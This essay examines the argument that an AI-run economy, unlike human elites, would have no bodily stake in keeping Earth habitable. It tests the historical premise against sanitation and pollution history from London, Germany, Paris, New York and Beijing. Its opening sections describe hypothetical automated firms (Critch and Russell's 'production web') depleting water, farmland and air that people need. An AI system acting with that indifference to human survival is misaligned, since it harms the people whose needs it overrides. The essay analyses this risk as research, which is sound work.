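# The Physical Needs of AI Infrastructure and of Human Life

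## What is the argument that AI and people need different environments?

People can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions. They need air with enough oxygen, clean water, food, and a climate in which crops grow and a body can shed its heat. The machines that run artificial intelligence (AI) need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, but not oxygen or food. Some researchers see a danger in this difference. Everyone who has ever ruled a country or owned a factory has had human bodily needs. If AI systems came to make the main decisions about land, energy and water, the decision-makers would for the first time not physically depend on Earth staying habitable for people.

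In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined automated companies depleting resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Critch and his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell included a similar story in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies.

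In this debate, a habitable place is one with the air, water, temperature, food supply and climate that people need to stay alive. A country could lose its forests, most of its wildlife and much of its comfort and still be habitable, so the argument is about something narrower and more serious than environmental damage in general.

### AI infrastructure and the people who run it

AI systems are software, but they depend on AI infrastructure, which means the chips, data centres (buildings full of computers), power plants, factories, mines and robots used to build and run them. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which directs US agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, lists some of the things a data centre depends on: transmission lines, gas pipelines, substations and transformers; gas turbines and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment; silicon wafers and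 finished chips; switches and routers; and storage hardware. The order covers AI facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load, along with the plants that make their components.

People own this infrastructure through companies. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is based on chips from five makers and misses some owners. Epoch AI notes that the developers OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own hardware, but these new owners would also be companies.

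People also decide how fast AI infrastructure grows, and they are spending heavily on it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of company guidance, puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026, with over $210 billion spent in the third quarter alone. These are company-wide totals, so they include some spending on things other than AI. Much of the construction depends on lenders and shareholders, and it slows if they lose confidence. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), the four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, and all of them except Microsoft had to draw on reserves or raise money. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers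 expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

Governments also play a part, though their officials breathe the affected air too. The same executive order instructs the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to help data centres through permitting by writing or changing rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, among other laws.

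An AI-run economy, meaning one in which AI systems make most production and investment decisions and do most of the work, would differ on this point. No such economy exists. A company whose human managers use AI to plan its warehouses is not one, and neither is a data centre that people finance, staff and can switch off.

### The argument in six steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

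1. Past elites lived in the same environment as everyone else.
2. Living in it gave them a reason to keep it habitable.
3. Machines need different physical conditions from people.
4. An AI-run economy could come to decide how land, energy, water and materials are used.
5. Such an economy would have no reason of its own to preserve habitability.
6. Growth or competition within it would use up or ruin what people need.

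Historians can test the claims about past elites against records of where the rich lived, which nuisances reached them, and which laws followed. Motives are harder to establish. A city may have built sewers after an epidemic because its governors feared for their own families, because its workers were dying, or because the public was furious, and historians can't tell which from the sewers alone. Rulers who have a reason to protect the air may also have stronger reasons not to.

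Engineers can measure what temperature, humidity and air quality a chip or a robot tolerates, as physiologists have done for people. The needs of machines and people can differ without conflicting. For example, a server might work equally well in air fit for people and in air that would kill them. Measurements can show that machines can do without something people need, but whether machines would ever take it away is a separate question.

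Whether an AI-run economy could come to control resources is a question of economics and politics. No such economy exists to observe, but economists can measure how much work AI does now, who owns the equipment and how investment decisions get made, and they can model what happens as automation spreads. The results of those models depend heavily on their assumptions, above all about whether laws and owners keep final control.

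The fifth step seems purely logical, and it depends mostly on the words "of its own". A chip plant doesn't need fish in the river, so making chips gives the plant's controller no reason to spare them. A reason could still come from outside, such as a law with penalties, a paying customer, or a goal that designers had put into the controlling system. The step therefore shows that the reason would be missing by default. It doesn't show whether anybody would supply one, or whether the controller would still act on it when doing so required a sacrifice.

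The final step of the argument depends on physics as well as economics. Scientists can calculate how much land and water a given amount of industry uses and how much heat it gives off, and so how large a machine economy would have to become before people ran short, but not whether it would grow that large. Critch and Russell address that question with a scenario in which the companies form what Critch calls a production web, a network of automated firms that trade with one another and need nothing from people. Other writers reach a similar outcome by reasoning about prices, and describe an "absolute disempowerment" in which people cannot meet their basic needs although the economy around them is rich.

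The last four of the six steps do not logically depend on the first two. Someone who doubts that rulers ever protected the air because they breathed it themselves can still believe that an AI-run economy would destroy it. The history matters for answering a natural objection, that societies have polluted for centuries and people are still here. If people are still here partly because the powerful had bodily needs, the past is a poor guide to a future in which the powerful have none. If those needs played no part, something else must have limited the damage, and it is important to know what that was and whether AI would remove it too.

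### Three reasons the powerful have had to keep the environment habitable

The owner of a dye works on a river might have three reasons to keep the water clean. The first is shared exposure, which means that the powerful suffer the same environmental harm, in their own bodies, as everyone else. He drinks from the river, so he suffers if he fouls it. The second is labour dependence. He needs dyers, and sick dyers work badly or not at all, so he would have a reason to care about the water even if he never touched it. The third is other people. The townspeople can sue him, vote for a council that will fine him, or burn down his works, and he may also be fond of them, so harm to them matters to him even when he isn't harmed himself.

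The owner has all of these reasons at once, so it is easy to mistake one for another. If he pipes in spring water for his own household, he has bought private protection from a harm that others still suffer, but he still depends on the dyers. If a hundred unemployed men are waiting at the gate, he can easily replace a sick dyer. If he is the magistrate's brother, the lawsuits stop. A ruler can lose any one of these reasons and keep the others, and the river is left with no protector among the powerful only when all of them are gone.

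The argument about AI is that machines could remove all three, though the conditions for removing each are quite different.

An AI system that makes decisions would share only part of people's exposure to environmental harm. Floods, heat or corrosive air can damage its hardware, but it does not drink, and unlike the dye-works owner, it does not have to pay to escape pollution. The argument depends on who actually makes the decisions. If human owners set the goals and AI systems carry them out, the owners still need clean air, and the question is still how far money can shield them.

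Dependence on human labour lasts longer. People work in the factories that make chips, turbines and transformers, and other people install and repair them. An economy would lose this reason to keep people healthy only when machines could do nearly all of that work, including mining and repairs. Even before then, the need for workers might not protect the wider population, since a few thousand technicians can live and work in buildings with filtered air. The commentary *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same reasoning to culture, accepting that cultures have so far evolved only within limits that kept people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that these limits would no longer apply once AI had made human labour obsolete. On this view, the need for workers has protected people without anyone having to intend it, so its disappearance could go unnoticed for some time.

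People can give the powerful a reason to act either by putting pressure on them or by being people they care about. Pressure depends on institutions. Voters, courts, customers, strikers and the fund managers in Bank of America's survey can all currently make a data-centre company change course. They would lose that power if AI systems made decisions faster than officials could follow, or if companies no longer needed human customers or human money. The nature of machines does not make this loss inevitable. A government can in principle fine an automated company as easily as any other, as long as it can still find out what the company does and enforce payment.

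The other form of this reason is concern for people. It is harder to predict whether AI systems would have it, because concern doesn't depend on having a body or needing a workforce. People sometimes protect strangers against their own interests. Designers might build an AI system that values human survival for its own sake, and much of AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a similar aim. Critch doubts that this would be enough. He argues that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies may not stop a process driven by competition, because others can take over whatever the restrained ones give up. For example, a company that spends money on clean rivers has to compete with companies that do not. His critics can reply that this is also true of companies run by people, and that regulation exists to deal with it.

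### Indifference, hostility and possibility

None of the six steps requires machines that hate people. Critch and Russell classify harms by who is accountable and what they intended. Some harms are intentional, as when criminals or states use weapons. Others come from what they call willful indifference, in which creators foresee pollution or the depletion of resources and accept it as a side effect of profit. The story of the automated companies falls under diffusion of responsibility, in which many actors contribute and no one in particular is to blame.

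Critch and Russell compare a closed network of automated companies to an algal bloom. Algae take energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and some blooms release toxins that unintentionally harm other sea life and human swimmers. Critch and Russell write that the companies would have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being", and could do harm in the ordinary course of business.

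Indifference can do as much harm as hostility, but it calls for different remedies. An enemy who wants people dead will look for a way around every obstacle, while a company that doesn't care about a river may leave it alone if a fine makes the water expensive or if a cheaper source exists. Anyone who takes the argument as a prediction of a machine uprising will watch for threats or attacks, when the relevant warning signs would be permits, land purchases and falling water tables.

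Critch and Russell call their narrative a fictional story and describe its later events as one way that things could play out. Such a story can support a claim that an outcome is possible if each event leads plausibly to the next and none breaks a law of physics or contradicts a well-established finding in economics. A forecast that the outcome will happen also needs probabilities, some idea of timing, and a reason to think that people would fail to step in while they still could. In the best ending Critch and Russell describe, people do shut the companies down, but afterwards live through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine, because by then they depend on those companies for their basic needs.

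## Did sharing air and water with everyone push elites to protect them?

Nineteenth-century cities offer some of the best records for testing the argument's first two steps, which concern past elites. Sewage from fast-growing populations ran into the wells and rivers people drank from and spread cholera, and the wealthy dominated many of the town councils that could respond. Between about 1850 and 1914, many of those councils built waterworks and sewers. Records show when each city built them, how many people had died there and often who held power, so historians can compare places where the powerful had different reasons to act. Cholera never made a whole city uninhabitable, and newcomers kept arriving, so these comparisons test how elites responded to a deadly but local harm.

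### The Thames in 1858

The best-known evidence that shared exposure pushed elites to act comes from London's Great Stink of 1858. That hot summer the Thames, which carried most of the city's sewage, stank so badly that members of Parliament could hardly use the rooms on the river side of their new building. Staff hung curtains soaked in chloride of lime over the windows. In mid-July the government introduced a bill to let the Metropolitan Board of Works borrow £3 million for new sewers, and it was law by 2 August.

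Cholera epidemics in 1848–49 and 1853–54 each killed more than 10,000 Londoners. Parliament created the Board in 1855, but London still lacked its main sewers in 1858, so the legislators' own discomfort probably explains why they then acted so quickly. They also thought they were in danger. Edwin Chadwick, the official whose 1842 report on labourers' living conditions shaped the British sanitary movement, believed that "all smell is disease", according to *Cholera and the Roots of Public Health*, an article in the history magazine Origins. If he was right, a member of Parliament who breathed the river air ran much the same risk as a dock worker.

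This episode is weaker evidence that shared exposure protects everyone than it first appears. The Board's engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, had already drawn up the plan, and the Board and the government had been arguing over its cost and where the sewage should go. The stench ended that argument but didn't start the reform. The finished sewers carried the waste past central London and released it untreated into the river further east, so the legislators got relief partly by moving the sewage closer to people living near the outfalls. One episode in one city also can't separate the effect of the smell on legislators from the effects of newspapers, voters and the memory of cholera, all of which added pressure for reform.

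### German waterworks after the cholera of 1866

In *Private Interest in the Public Good*, Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner (2026) studied more than 2,500 German cities to test whether the cholera epidemic of 1866 led them to build modern waterworks, meaning the pumping stations, reservoirs and pipes that supply a town from a central source. In cities that the epidemic spared, the chance of a waterworks opening in any given year was 1.1%. Cholera raised that chance by 0.4 percentage points, or about 35%.

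If both rates had stayed constant from 1866 to 1911, the extra 0.4 points a year would have produced a gap of about 10 points, with waterworks in about 49% of the stricken cities and 39% of the spared ones. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner find an actual gap of 11 points in 1911, close to this rough estimate. The same arithmetic implies that about four in five of the stricken cities with waterworks by then would have built them without the epidemic.

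Comparing cities that had cholera with cities that escaped it could mislead, because cholera spreads most easily in crowded, fast-growing towns with bad water, and those towns had reasons to build waterworks even without an epidemic. The economic historians Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner therefore looked for cholera that had reached towns for reasons unconnected with their water supply. In 1866 Prussia was at war with Austria, and soldiers spread the disease as they moved to places their commanders had chosen on military grounds. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner used an epidemiological model to isolate the part of each city's mortality that came from troop movements, and found that this part also led to more waterworks. The method works only if the troops affected waterworks through cholera and in no other way. If armies travelled mainly through railway towns, for example, and railway towns were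 richer, some of the effect could come from the railways.

The response also depended on who ran the town. People of working age made up about two-thirds of the dead, and skilled workers died along with the unskilled. Manufacturers needed trained people to run their looms and steam engines, and the machines earned less until they could replace the workers they had lost. Economists call this capital-skill complementarity, meaning that machinery and skill make each other more valuable. Large landowners needed labour too, but they could replace a field hand more easily than a manufacturer could replace a machinist. Cities that had suffered from cholera tended to build where commercial and industrial elites were strong, but few did where agricultural elites were strong, even after severe epidemics. The pattern holds when Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner account for industries that used a lot of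 water, so the manufacturers weren't simply buying water for their factories.

On this account, German elites paid for clean water because they depended on workers' labour, not because they were exposed to the same dirty water. If a landowner and a mill owner lived in the same stricken town and drank the same water, fear for their own health should have motivated both about equally.

Landowners and manufacturers didn't always both live in the cities. *The Mortality Impact of Cholera in Germany* (Kappner, 2025) counts nearly half a million cholera deaths in the nineteenth century and finds that death rates in cities averaged 3.5 times those in the countryside. A landowner could wait out an epidemic on his estate, while a manufacturer usually lived near his works. The contrast between the two groups could therefore reflect different exposure as well as different needs for labour. Gallardo-Albarrán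 and Kappner also draw on qualitative evidence that employers with productive machinery and skilled workers pushed for reform to avoid labour shortages in future epidemics. This makes labour dependence the better explanation, though some manufacturers may also have feared for their own families.

### What Prussian politicians built without pressure

Besides infection and lost output, the rich had reason to fear workers' anger. Evidence from Prussia, the largest German state, makes it possible to examine this last motive separately. Economic historians have traced the biographies of more than 5,000 Prussian politicians who held office between 1867 and 1914 and classed each as a landowner if he or his relatives owned farmland. They call the others, mostly businessmen, officials and professionals, the landless elite. Across 335 counties and large towns, those where the landless elite held more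 power had more public health services by 1911, such as waterworks, sewers, hospitals and nursing homes.

The association is modest. When the landless elite's power is one standard deviation higher, provision is about 0.16 standard deviations higher, or about 0.11 when comparing places within the same province. Landless politicians may also have won office in places that would have built more services anyway. To address this, the historians predicted landowners' power from the share of "knight estates" in the mid-nineteenth century, whose owners had a right to a seat in the county assembly until the 1870s. The association remained, and the estimates were somewhat larger.

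Counties under landless politicians provided more hospitals and other medical care than counties under landowners, but only where the workers' movement was strong, with many strikes, high union membership and many votes for the Social Democratic Party. Landless politicians did more on waterworks, sewers and other measures that prevent disease whether the movement was strong or weak.

The contrast makes sense given what a rich man could buy for himself. He saw his doctor at home or in a private clinic, so he had reason to support a public hospital mainly when he had workers to placate. But a sewer system cost more than most rich families could pay, and an infection that began in a poor street could reach his own. Workers' parties campaigned for free medical care and gave sewers much less attention, so nobody had to force the manufacturers to build them.

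Two votes in the German parliament fit the same pattern. In 1883 members voted 136 to 134 to narrow a bill on compulsory health insurance, mainly by excluding farm workers, and landowners were more likely to support the cut. In 1900 members voted 165 to 66 against requiring meat to be inspected for trichinella, a parasitic worm, and landowners were again more likely to oppose the health measure. The strength of the Social Democrats in a member's district was correlated with his vote on insurance but not with his vote on inspection.

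These results show that much prevention happened without a threat from workers. They can't show whether the manufacturers were protecting their own health or their businesses, because either motive would lead a city run by manufacturers to build sewers even when its workers weren't protesting. Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. When the city council of Essen hesitated over the cost of a waterworks, the steelmaker Krupp and other businessmen offered an interest-free loan. Krupp needed healthy workers, but steelmaking also uses large amounts of water.

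### Epidemics that produced no reform

The slow response to cholera in Linz, Austria, suggests that sharing water was not enough to push elites to protect it. More than 900 people there fell ill with cholera in 1855, and about 430 died. According to Pichler-Baumgartner (2017), in *The Overrated Effect of Cholera and Typhoid Fever on Sanitary Reform*, discussion of a modern water supply did not begin until more than ten years later. When the council accepted in 1868 that bad drinking water was connected with cholera and typhoid, it cited findings from other cities and did not connect this with an outbreak that had killed 36 people in Linz two years before.

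German cities were uneven too. *Water, Politics, and Disease* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024) compares 77 Prussian cities. Some cities where deaths had jumped by more than 75% in 1866 built waterworks within a few years, but so did cities with far fewer deaths, and several badly hit ones waited until the 1890s. This doesn't contradict the later study of 2,500 cities. An extra 0.4 percentage points a year across 77 cities would mean about one additional waterworks every three years, which differences in size and wealth could easily hide. But the Prussian comparison does show that a council could see many of its citizens die and still put off building for decades. Kappner himself had earlier doubted that epidemics forced cities into good water reform. He based this view, in *"Cholera Forcing" and the Urban Water Infrastructure* (Kappner, 2019), on Berlin, where the council was unwilling to pay for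 waterworks and a Prussian state agency signed a contract with a private company instead. He suggested that Berlin's experience was typical of western Europe.

Hamburg was rich and built its waterworks early, but it still suffered a disastrous cholera epidemic in 1892. After a great fire in 1842, the city built a system that piped water from the River Elbe. By 1852 it had plans to filter that water, but it didn't carry them out for forty years. Its leading citizens wanted to avoid quarantines that would interrupt trade, and they favoured the miasma theory, which blamed cholera on foul air and so made quarantine seem pointless. The 1892 epidemic spread through the unfiltered supply. Neighbouring Altona drew on the same river but filtered the water, and it escaped the epidemic.

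The Great Stink and the Hamburg epidemic show that shared exposure can push elites to act only through what they believe is harming them. A false theory of disease led London's legislators to build sewers that did remove a source of cholera, while much the same theory helped to excuse inaction in Hamburg. Elites' business interests can also influence what they believe. Sharing contaminated water gives them no reason to clean it up if they don't know it is contaminated.

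### Costs, votes and connections

Councils that wanted clean water still had to pay for it. Larger cities generally built their systems earlier because they could spread the cost over more taxpayers and customers. Hamburg and Frankfurt were wealthy and built theirs with little difficulty. Berlin, Altona and Magdeburg, which were short of money or unwilling to borrow, turned at first to private companies. The survey *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024) puts water and canal projects at about a fifth of the debt of German municipalities with more than 50,000 people around 1910.

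The survey also covers the work of the economic historian Jonathan Chapman, who found that falling interest rates late in the century encouraged English towns to borrow and build. Cheaper loans could thus hasten sewer building where illness alone had not been enough.

Chapman's findings on voting fit less well with the idea that rich rulers look after shared water. In annual data on 150 English towns, he found that spending on public goods rose as more people gained the vote, then fell as the vote spread further. He argues that the rich feared high taxes and the poor could not afford the cost. An earlier study of 55 towns by Toke Aidt and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with the middle classes most opposed to spending, but when Chapman repeated its analysis, he found that a few large towns accounted for most of the result. On his account, wealthy voters put low taxes ahead of sanitation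 even though they lived in the same towns as everyone else.

German elites were no more democratic than English ones, but they often built sanitary works anyway. Many Prussian towns divided voters into three classes by the tax they paid, and each class elected a third of the council. Between 1886 and 1894 the head of the Krupp family paid so much tax that he alone elected a third of Essen's council. Bremen, whose senators held office for life, finished its water system in 1873. The difference from England seems to be what the people with the votes stood to gain. Gallardo-Albarrán observes that a self-interested elite could bring about sanitary reform when reform suited it.

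Improvements that suited the elite did not always do much for everyone else's health. In Gallardo-Albarrán's study of 99 German cities between 1877 and 1913, new waterworks accounted for only about 6% of the fall in the overall death rate and 8% of the fall in infant deaths. Without good sewers, people with piped water were still exposed to human waste in other ways.

Paris kept local records detailed enough to show who benefited first. *Income versus Sanitation* (Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal, 2014) followed deaths, rents and sewer connections in the city's 80 neighbourhoods from 1880 to 1914. In 1876 the average rent was 3,200 francs near the Champs-Élysées and 179 francs in Charonne, in the east, and people in the privileged west could expect to live almost eight years longer than those in the poor eastern districts. By the mid-1880s two-thirds of buildings were on the public water supply,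 and the larger problem was getting rid of dirty water. That required a direct connection to the sewers, which the building's owner had to pay for.

Connections saved lives, and Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in either income or sanitation added about two years to life expectancy. But rich neighbourhoods connected first, so the gap in death rates between rich and poor districts widened for a time. The poor of Paris walked the same streets and breathed much the same air as the rich, but protection was often limited to individual buildings when it could be.

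Elsewhere the networks spread more slowly. In colonial Calcutta, only 14% of houses were at one point connected to the water mains. By 1938, 42% of Colombian towns with more than 15,000 people had some kind of sewerage, but in Bogotá, the capital, only about one building in seven was connected. Gallardo-Albarrán blames social and political discrimination, among other causes, and notes that the minority with access made sure to pay as little as possible for it.

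### Which motive did the most work?

The strongest evidence that elites acted because they depended on workers' labour comes from Germany. Cholera raised building rates most where employers had the most to lose from the deaths of skilled workers, and the study of 2,500 cities comes closest to showing that the epidemic was a cause. Even by its estimate, most waterworks have to be explained by the growth of cities, the needs of industry, and the wealth and credit available to councils. Political pressure seems to have mattered more for hospitals than for sewers, and how votes and fees were distributed helped decide whether a town built and who benefited.

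The effect of shared exposure is harder to measure, because the manufacturers who needed workers also lived closest to them. It probably mattered most when the rich could not easily leave, could not buy a private substitute, and believed the harm was real. All three conditions held along the Thames for a few weeks in 1858. None of these studies compares employers who depended equally on skilled labour but lived at different distances from the disease, which would be a cleaner test.

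If German cities got clean water more because elites needed workers than because elites were exposed to the same water, automation could remove an important protection even while people still owned and ran everything. Prussian landowners come closest in these records to a ruling group that needed little skilled labour. They drank water like everyone else, but in the cities where they were powerful, even a severe epidemic seldom led to the building of a waterworks.

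## What happened when decision-makers could escape the damage?

In 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society* that modern industrial hazards affect rich and poor alike. In his famous phrase, poverty is hierarchical, smog is democratic. Money decides who goes hungry, but on Beck's account reactor fallout and poisons in air, water and food reach everybody, including the people who profit from producing them. He called this return of harm to its makers the boomerang effect. If he was right, private protection would fail against the worst modern pollution, and the powerful would always have a reason to prevent it for the sake of their own health.

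Researchers on environmental justice have mostly found that pollution does the most harm to poor people and racial minorities. In Houston in the early 1980s, the sociologist Robert Bullard found that companies and officials had put waste sites mainly in Black neighbourhoods. In Delhi, poor people tend to live in the more polluted districts and to work outdoors when the air is at its worst.

Becker (2006), in *"Not ist hierarchisch, Smog ist demokratisch" oder "Umweltbelastungen sind sozial ungleich verteilt"?*, traced the disagreement to the pollutants each side had in mind. Iodine-131 from Chernobyl and dioxin in the air spread widely enough to fit Beck's description. Arsenic in the soil around a copper smelter and fumes along a main road stay near their source, and people with money can live elsewhere. Becker thought most of the pollution people notice is local. Even Chernobyl's fallout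 affected some people more than others, because many residents of moderately contaminated parts of Ukraine and Belarus had only local crops to eat. She also pointed out that tall factory chimneys had spread air pollution more evenly in West Germany than in the United States, which may be one reason the boomerang effect looked more convincing to a West German.

Marshall (1999), one of Beck's critics, agreed in *Globalisation, Environmental Degradation and Ulrich Beck's Risk Society* that ozone loss and the greenhouse effect cross class lines, but argued that local hazards reinforce class divisions and that richer people cope better even with global hazards. The distinction between local and global hazards matters for the argument about AI because a loss of habitability would be a global harm. The evidence from Houston and Delhi shows that money can buy distance from a dump or a busy road,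 but not that it could buy a way out of a failing climate. Still, a ruler who can put off the harm for twenty years may behave much like one who can avoid it altogether.

### Flight from New York, filters in Beijing

When cholera reached New York in the summer of 1832, many of the wealthy left. The epidemic killed 3,500 people by official count in about three months, or 1.5% of the population. The economists Tassier and Barr (2023) quote the historian Charles Rosenberg, who describes farmhouses and country homes filling up for thirty miles around while the poor stayed behind because they had no choice. One sarcastic observer claimed that 50,000 people, about a fifth of the city, had fled, but Rosenberg treats the figure as an exaggeration.

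Some of the rich also persuaded themselves that the city had nothing to fix. John Pintard, a former secretary of the New York Chamber of Commerce, wrote to his daughter that the sick were mostly "the very scum of the city", and that the sooner they recovered or died, the sooner the disease would end. Deaths did cluster in Five Points, a slum on a filled-in pond that drained badly, but Tassier and Barr's map shows cholera deaths across the whole city. The flight of the rich didn't rule out reform. New York built a better water supply, the Croton Aqueduct, but it opened in 1842, ten years after the epidemic, and the city wanted the water for fighting fires as well as for drinking.

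Moving away permanently protected the rich less than they probably expected, because they misunderstood the danger. Tassier and Barr also analysed deaths from infectious disease between 1868 and 1910. The death rate was 16% below the city's average in the Fifteenth and Sixteenth Wards, where many affluent families had settled, and 19% below it in the Tenth Ward, a poor and extremely crowded district of Jewish immigrants.

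China's leaders understood the danger of their polluted air better. In 2011 internet users found that the Broad Group, a Chinese maker of air conditioners and purifiers, had been advertising its sales to them. According to South China Morning Post's *Breath of fresh air for leaders*, a dealer's website listed at least 200 of the company's purifiers inside Zhongnanhai, the walled compound in Beijing where the leaders live and work, including some in the swimming pools and gyms. Discover's *Chinese elite breathe cleaner air than their countrymen* quoted a New York Times report in which the company's vice president gave a similar total, but for a wider area that included the Great Hall of the People. Both figures come from people selling the purifiers, and neither shows how clean the indoor air was.

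The news angered people in Beijing, who already knew that senior officials received special supplies of food and cigarettes. It came during an argument about whether the government was hiding how bad the smog was. The US Embassy published hourly readings from its own monitor, and The World, an American radio programme, reported that even some state-run media had begun to discuss the gap between those readings and the official account.

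Two years later the same government began one of the largest clean-up campaigns any country has attempted. In 2013 China had its worst smog since 1961, and in December it covered 25 of 31 provinces and affected more than 800 million people. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Beijing Addresses Its Air Pollution Problem*, the action plan of September 2013 required cities to cut coarse particles by at least 10% from their 2012 level within five years. The region around Beijing had to cut PM2.5, the fine particles that do the most harm to health, by about 25%. By the end of 2017 China had met almost all of the main targets.

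Leaders with filtered homes probably acted more because of public anger than to protect themselves and their families. They were among the best-protected people in Beijing and had tolerated bad air for years. By 2013 the smog was too widespread to deny, and people could check the official account against the embassy's readings. Personal concern could still have been part of the reason, since purifiers don't help anyone who goes outside and officials have relatives living elsewhere in the city. Xi Jinping had also just become leader and made the environment one of his main themes, so the effects of the crisis and the change of leadership are hard to separate.

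It is clearer how the government made its officials comply. From 2013 it published live PM2.5-based readings for 74 cities, which let Beijing see which local officials were failing. The plan gave local officials numerical targets, and Xi's anti-corruption drive made them afraid to ignore orders. They may have cleaned up their cities' air mainly to protect their careers.

The Chinese campaign counts against the claim that the powerful protect only the air they breathe. But China's leaders depended on the work of the people outside the compound, and on enough of their consent to keep order, so the campaign doesn't show that rulers would have done the same if they had needed nothing from those people.

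### Boyce's rule about power and pollution

The economist James Boyce has proposed a general rule for cases like these, which he calls the power-weighted social decision rule (*The environmental consequences of inequality*, Boyce, 2023). Every polluting activity benefits some people and harms others. A society that counted everyone equally would allow the activity only if the total gains exceeded the total losses. Under Boyce's rule, each person's gain or loss is multiplied by that person's power, and societies end up with the level of pollution that maximizes the weighted total.

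Suppose a smelter earns its owners $10 million a year and does $30 million of damage to its neighbours. If a dollar counts the same for both groups, the net loss is $20 million, and the smelter should close or clean up. If a dollar to the owners counts four times as much as a dollar to the neighbours, the weighted gain is $40 million against a loss of $30 million, and the smelter goes on polluting. If the neighbours' losses are given zero weight, it goes on polluting however much damage it does. Boyce's example of a zero weight is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2017 decision to leave out climate damage beyond US borders when it weighed the costs and benefits of limiting power-plant emissions.

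Private protection makes the imbalance worse. Affluent people can live in cleaner places, buy purifiers and bottled water, and get better medical care. Boyce doesn't think they can escape the damage altogether, but they weigh a small share of the costs against a large share of the benefits. He does not apply his rule to AI, but it also covers that argument. People's weight in decisions comes from votes, money and the ability to withhold their work. In an AI-run economy where they had lost all of these, their weight would approach zero, and the rule would predict unlimited damage unless the system's designers had given people a weight for their own sake.

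If the rule is right, pollution should fall mainly on the less powerful, and more unequal societies should have more of it. Studies of where companies and governments put waste sites and polluting plants support the first prediction fairly well. Boyce and Mariano Torras tested the second in *Income, Inequality, and Pollution* (1998). Economists had recently found that air and water pollution seemed to rise as countries grew richer and then fall once average income passed a turning point of at most about $8,000 a year. Torras and Boyce reanalysed the same international data, adding adult literacy, political rights and civil liberties, and income inequality as indicators of how widely a country shared power.

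Countries with lower literacy, fewer rights and more unequal incomes tended to have dirtier air and water. Once Torras and Boyce allowed for these differences, the effect of average income weakened, and for some pollutants it vanished. Boyce describes this work in Scientific American's *How Economic Inequality Harms the Environment*. He also describes a 1999 follow-up on the 50 US states, in which he and his co-authors measured the distribution of power by voter turnout, high-school completion, the fairness of taxes and access to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. States with a less equal distribution of power had weaker environmental policies, and those with weaker policies had more environmental damage and poorer public health.

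These are comparisons between places at roughly one time, so they can't establish that inequality caused the pollution. Literacy and civil liberties are also indirect measures of how equally people share power. A country with few schools and no free press may simply have a government too weak to run an inspectorate.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. Boyce cites studies that link inequality with species loss, carbon emissions and air pollution in Chinese regions, but he accepts that the evidence is strongest for visible harms to health and less conclusive for climate change. *The Economics of Inequality and the Environment* (Drupp, Kornek and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider literature and concludes that neither theory nor evidence clearly shows a systematic relationship. Several studies have found that more unequal countries emit less carbon per person. One possible explanation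 is that poor households tend to spend more of an extra $100 on fuel and other polluting goods than rich households do, so redistributing income can raise emissions. Economists have barely tested Boyce's claims about political power, and Drupp and colleagues know of no clear evidence that rich citizens care less about the environment than poor ones.

Evidence from US cities fits Boyce's argument and, to a lesser extent, Beck's. In the 5% of metropolitan areas with the widest racial gaps in exposure to industrial air pollution, white residents on average breathe dirtier air than white residents of places with smaller gaps. Where white residents were better protected than their neighbours, there seems to have been less pressure to clean up, and some of the pollution reached them anyway.

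### How stored wealth delays the harm

In *Human and Nature Dynamics (HANDY)* (2014), the applied mathematician Safa Motesharrei, the political scientist Jorge Rivas and the atmospheric scientist Eugenia Kalnay modelled what happens when the powerful can delay a harm but not avoid it for ever. They adapted a standard predator-prey model, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. It tracks commoners, elites, nature, and a store of wealth that both groups live on. Only the commoners work, turning nature into wealth, and nature regrows at a limited rate. Each member of the elite draws several times a commoner's share from the store.

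While the store is large enough, everyone eats normally and about 1% of each group dies each year. When it falls below a threshold, rations shrink in proportion, and the death rate climbs towards 7% as people approach starvation. If elites draw ten times the ration of commoners and the store has dropped to a tenth of the threshold, commoners get a tenth of what they need, and 6.4% of them die each year. Elites also get a tenth of their usual ration, but that is still a full subsistence diet, so their death rate stays at 1%. Their numbers keep growing at the normal 2% a year while the commoners who feed them starve. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay suggest that delays like this could explain why the rulers of some past societies carried on as usual while disaster approached.

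Some runs of the model end with nature exhausted and everybody dead. In others, the elites take so much that the commoners starve first, nature recovers, and the elites then die because nobody is left to work. The loss of labour harms the elites too late to change what they do. If machines did the commoners' work, this second kind of collapse would no longer threaten the elites. The three researchers did not model this, but it follows from their equations.

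HANDY got a lot of press coverage in 2014, partly because newspapers called it a NASA study. NASA replied that it had neither commissioned nor reviewed the paper, although the researchers had used tools developed in a separate NASA project. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist known for his work on the collapse of ancient societies, objected that there was no evidence that elite consumption had caused any of those collapses.

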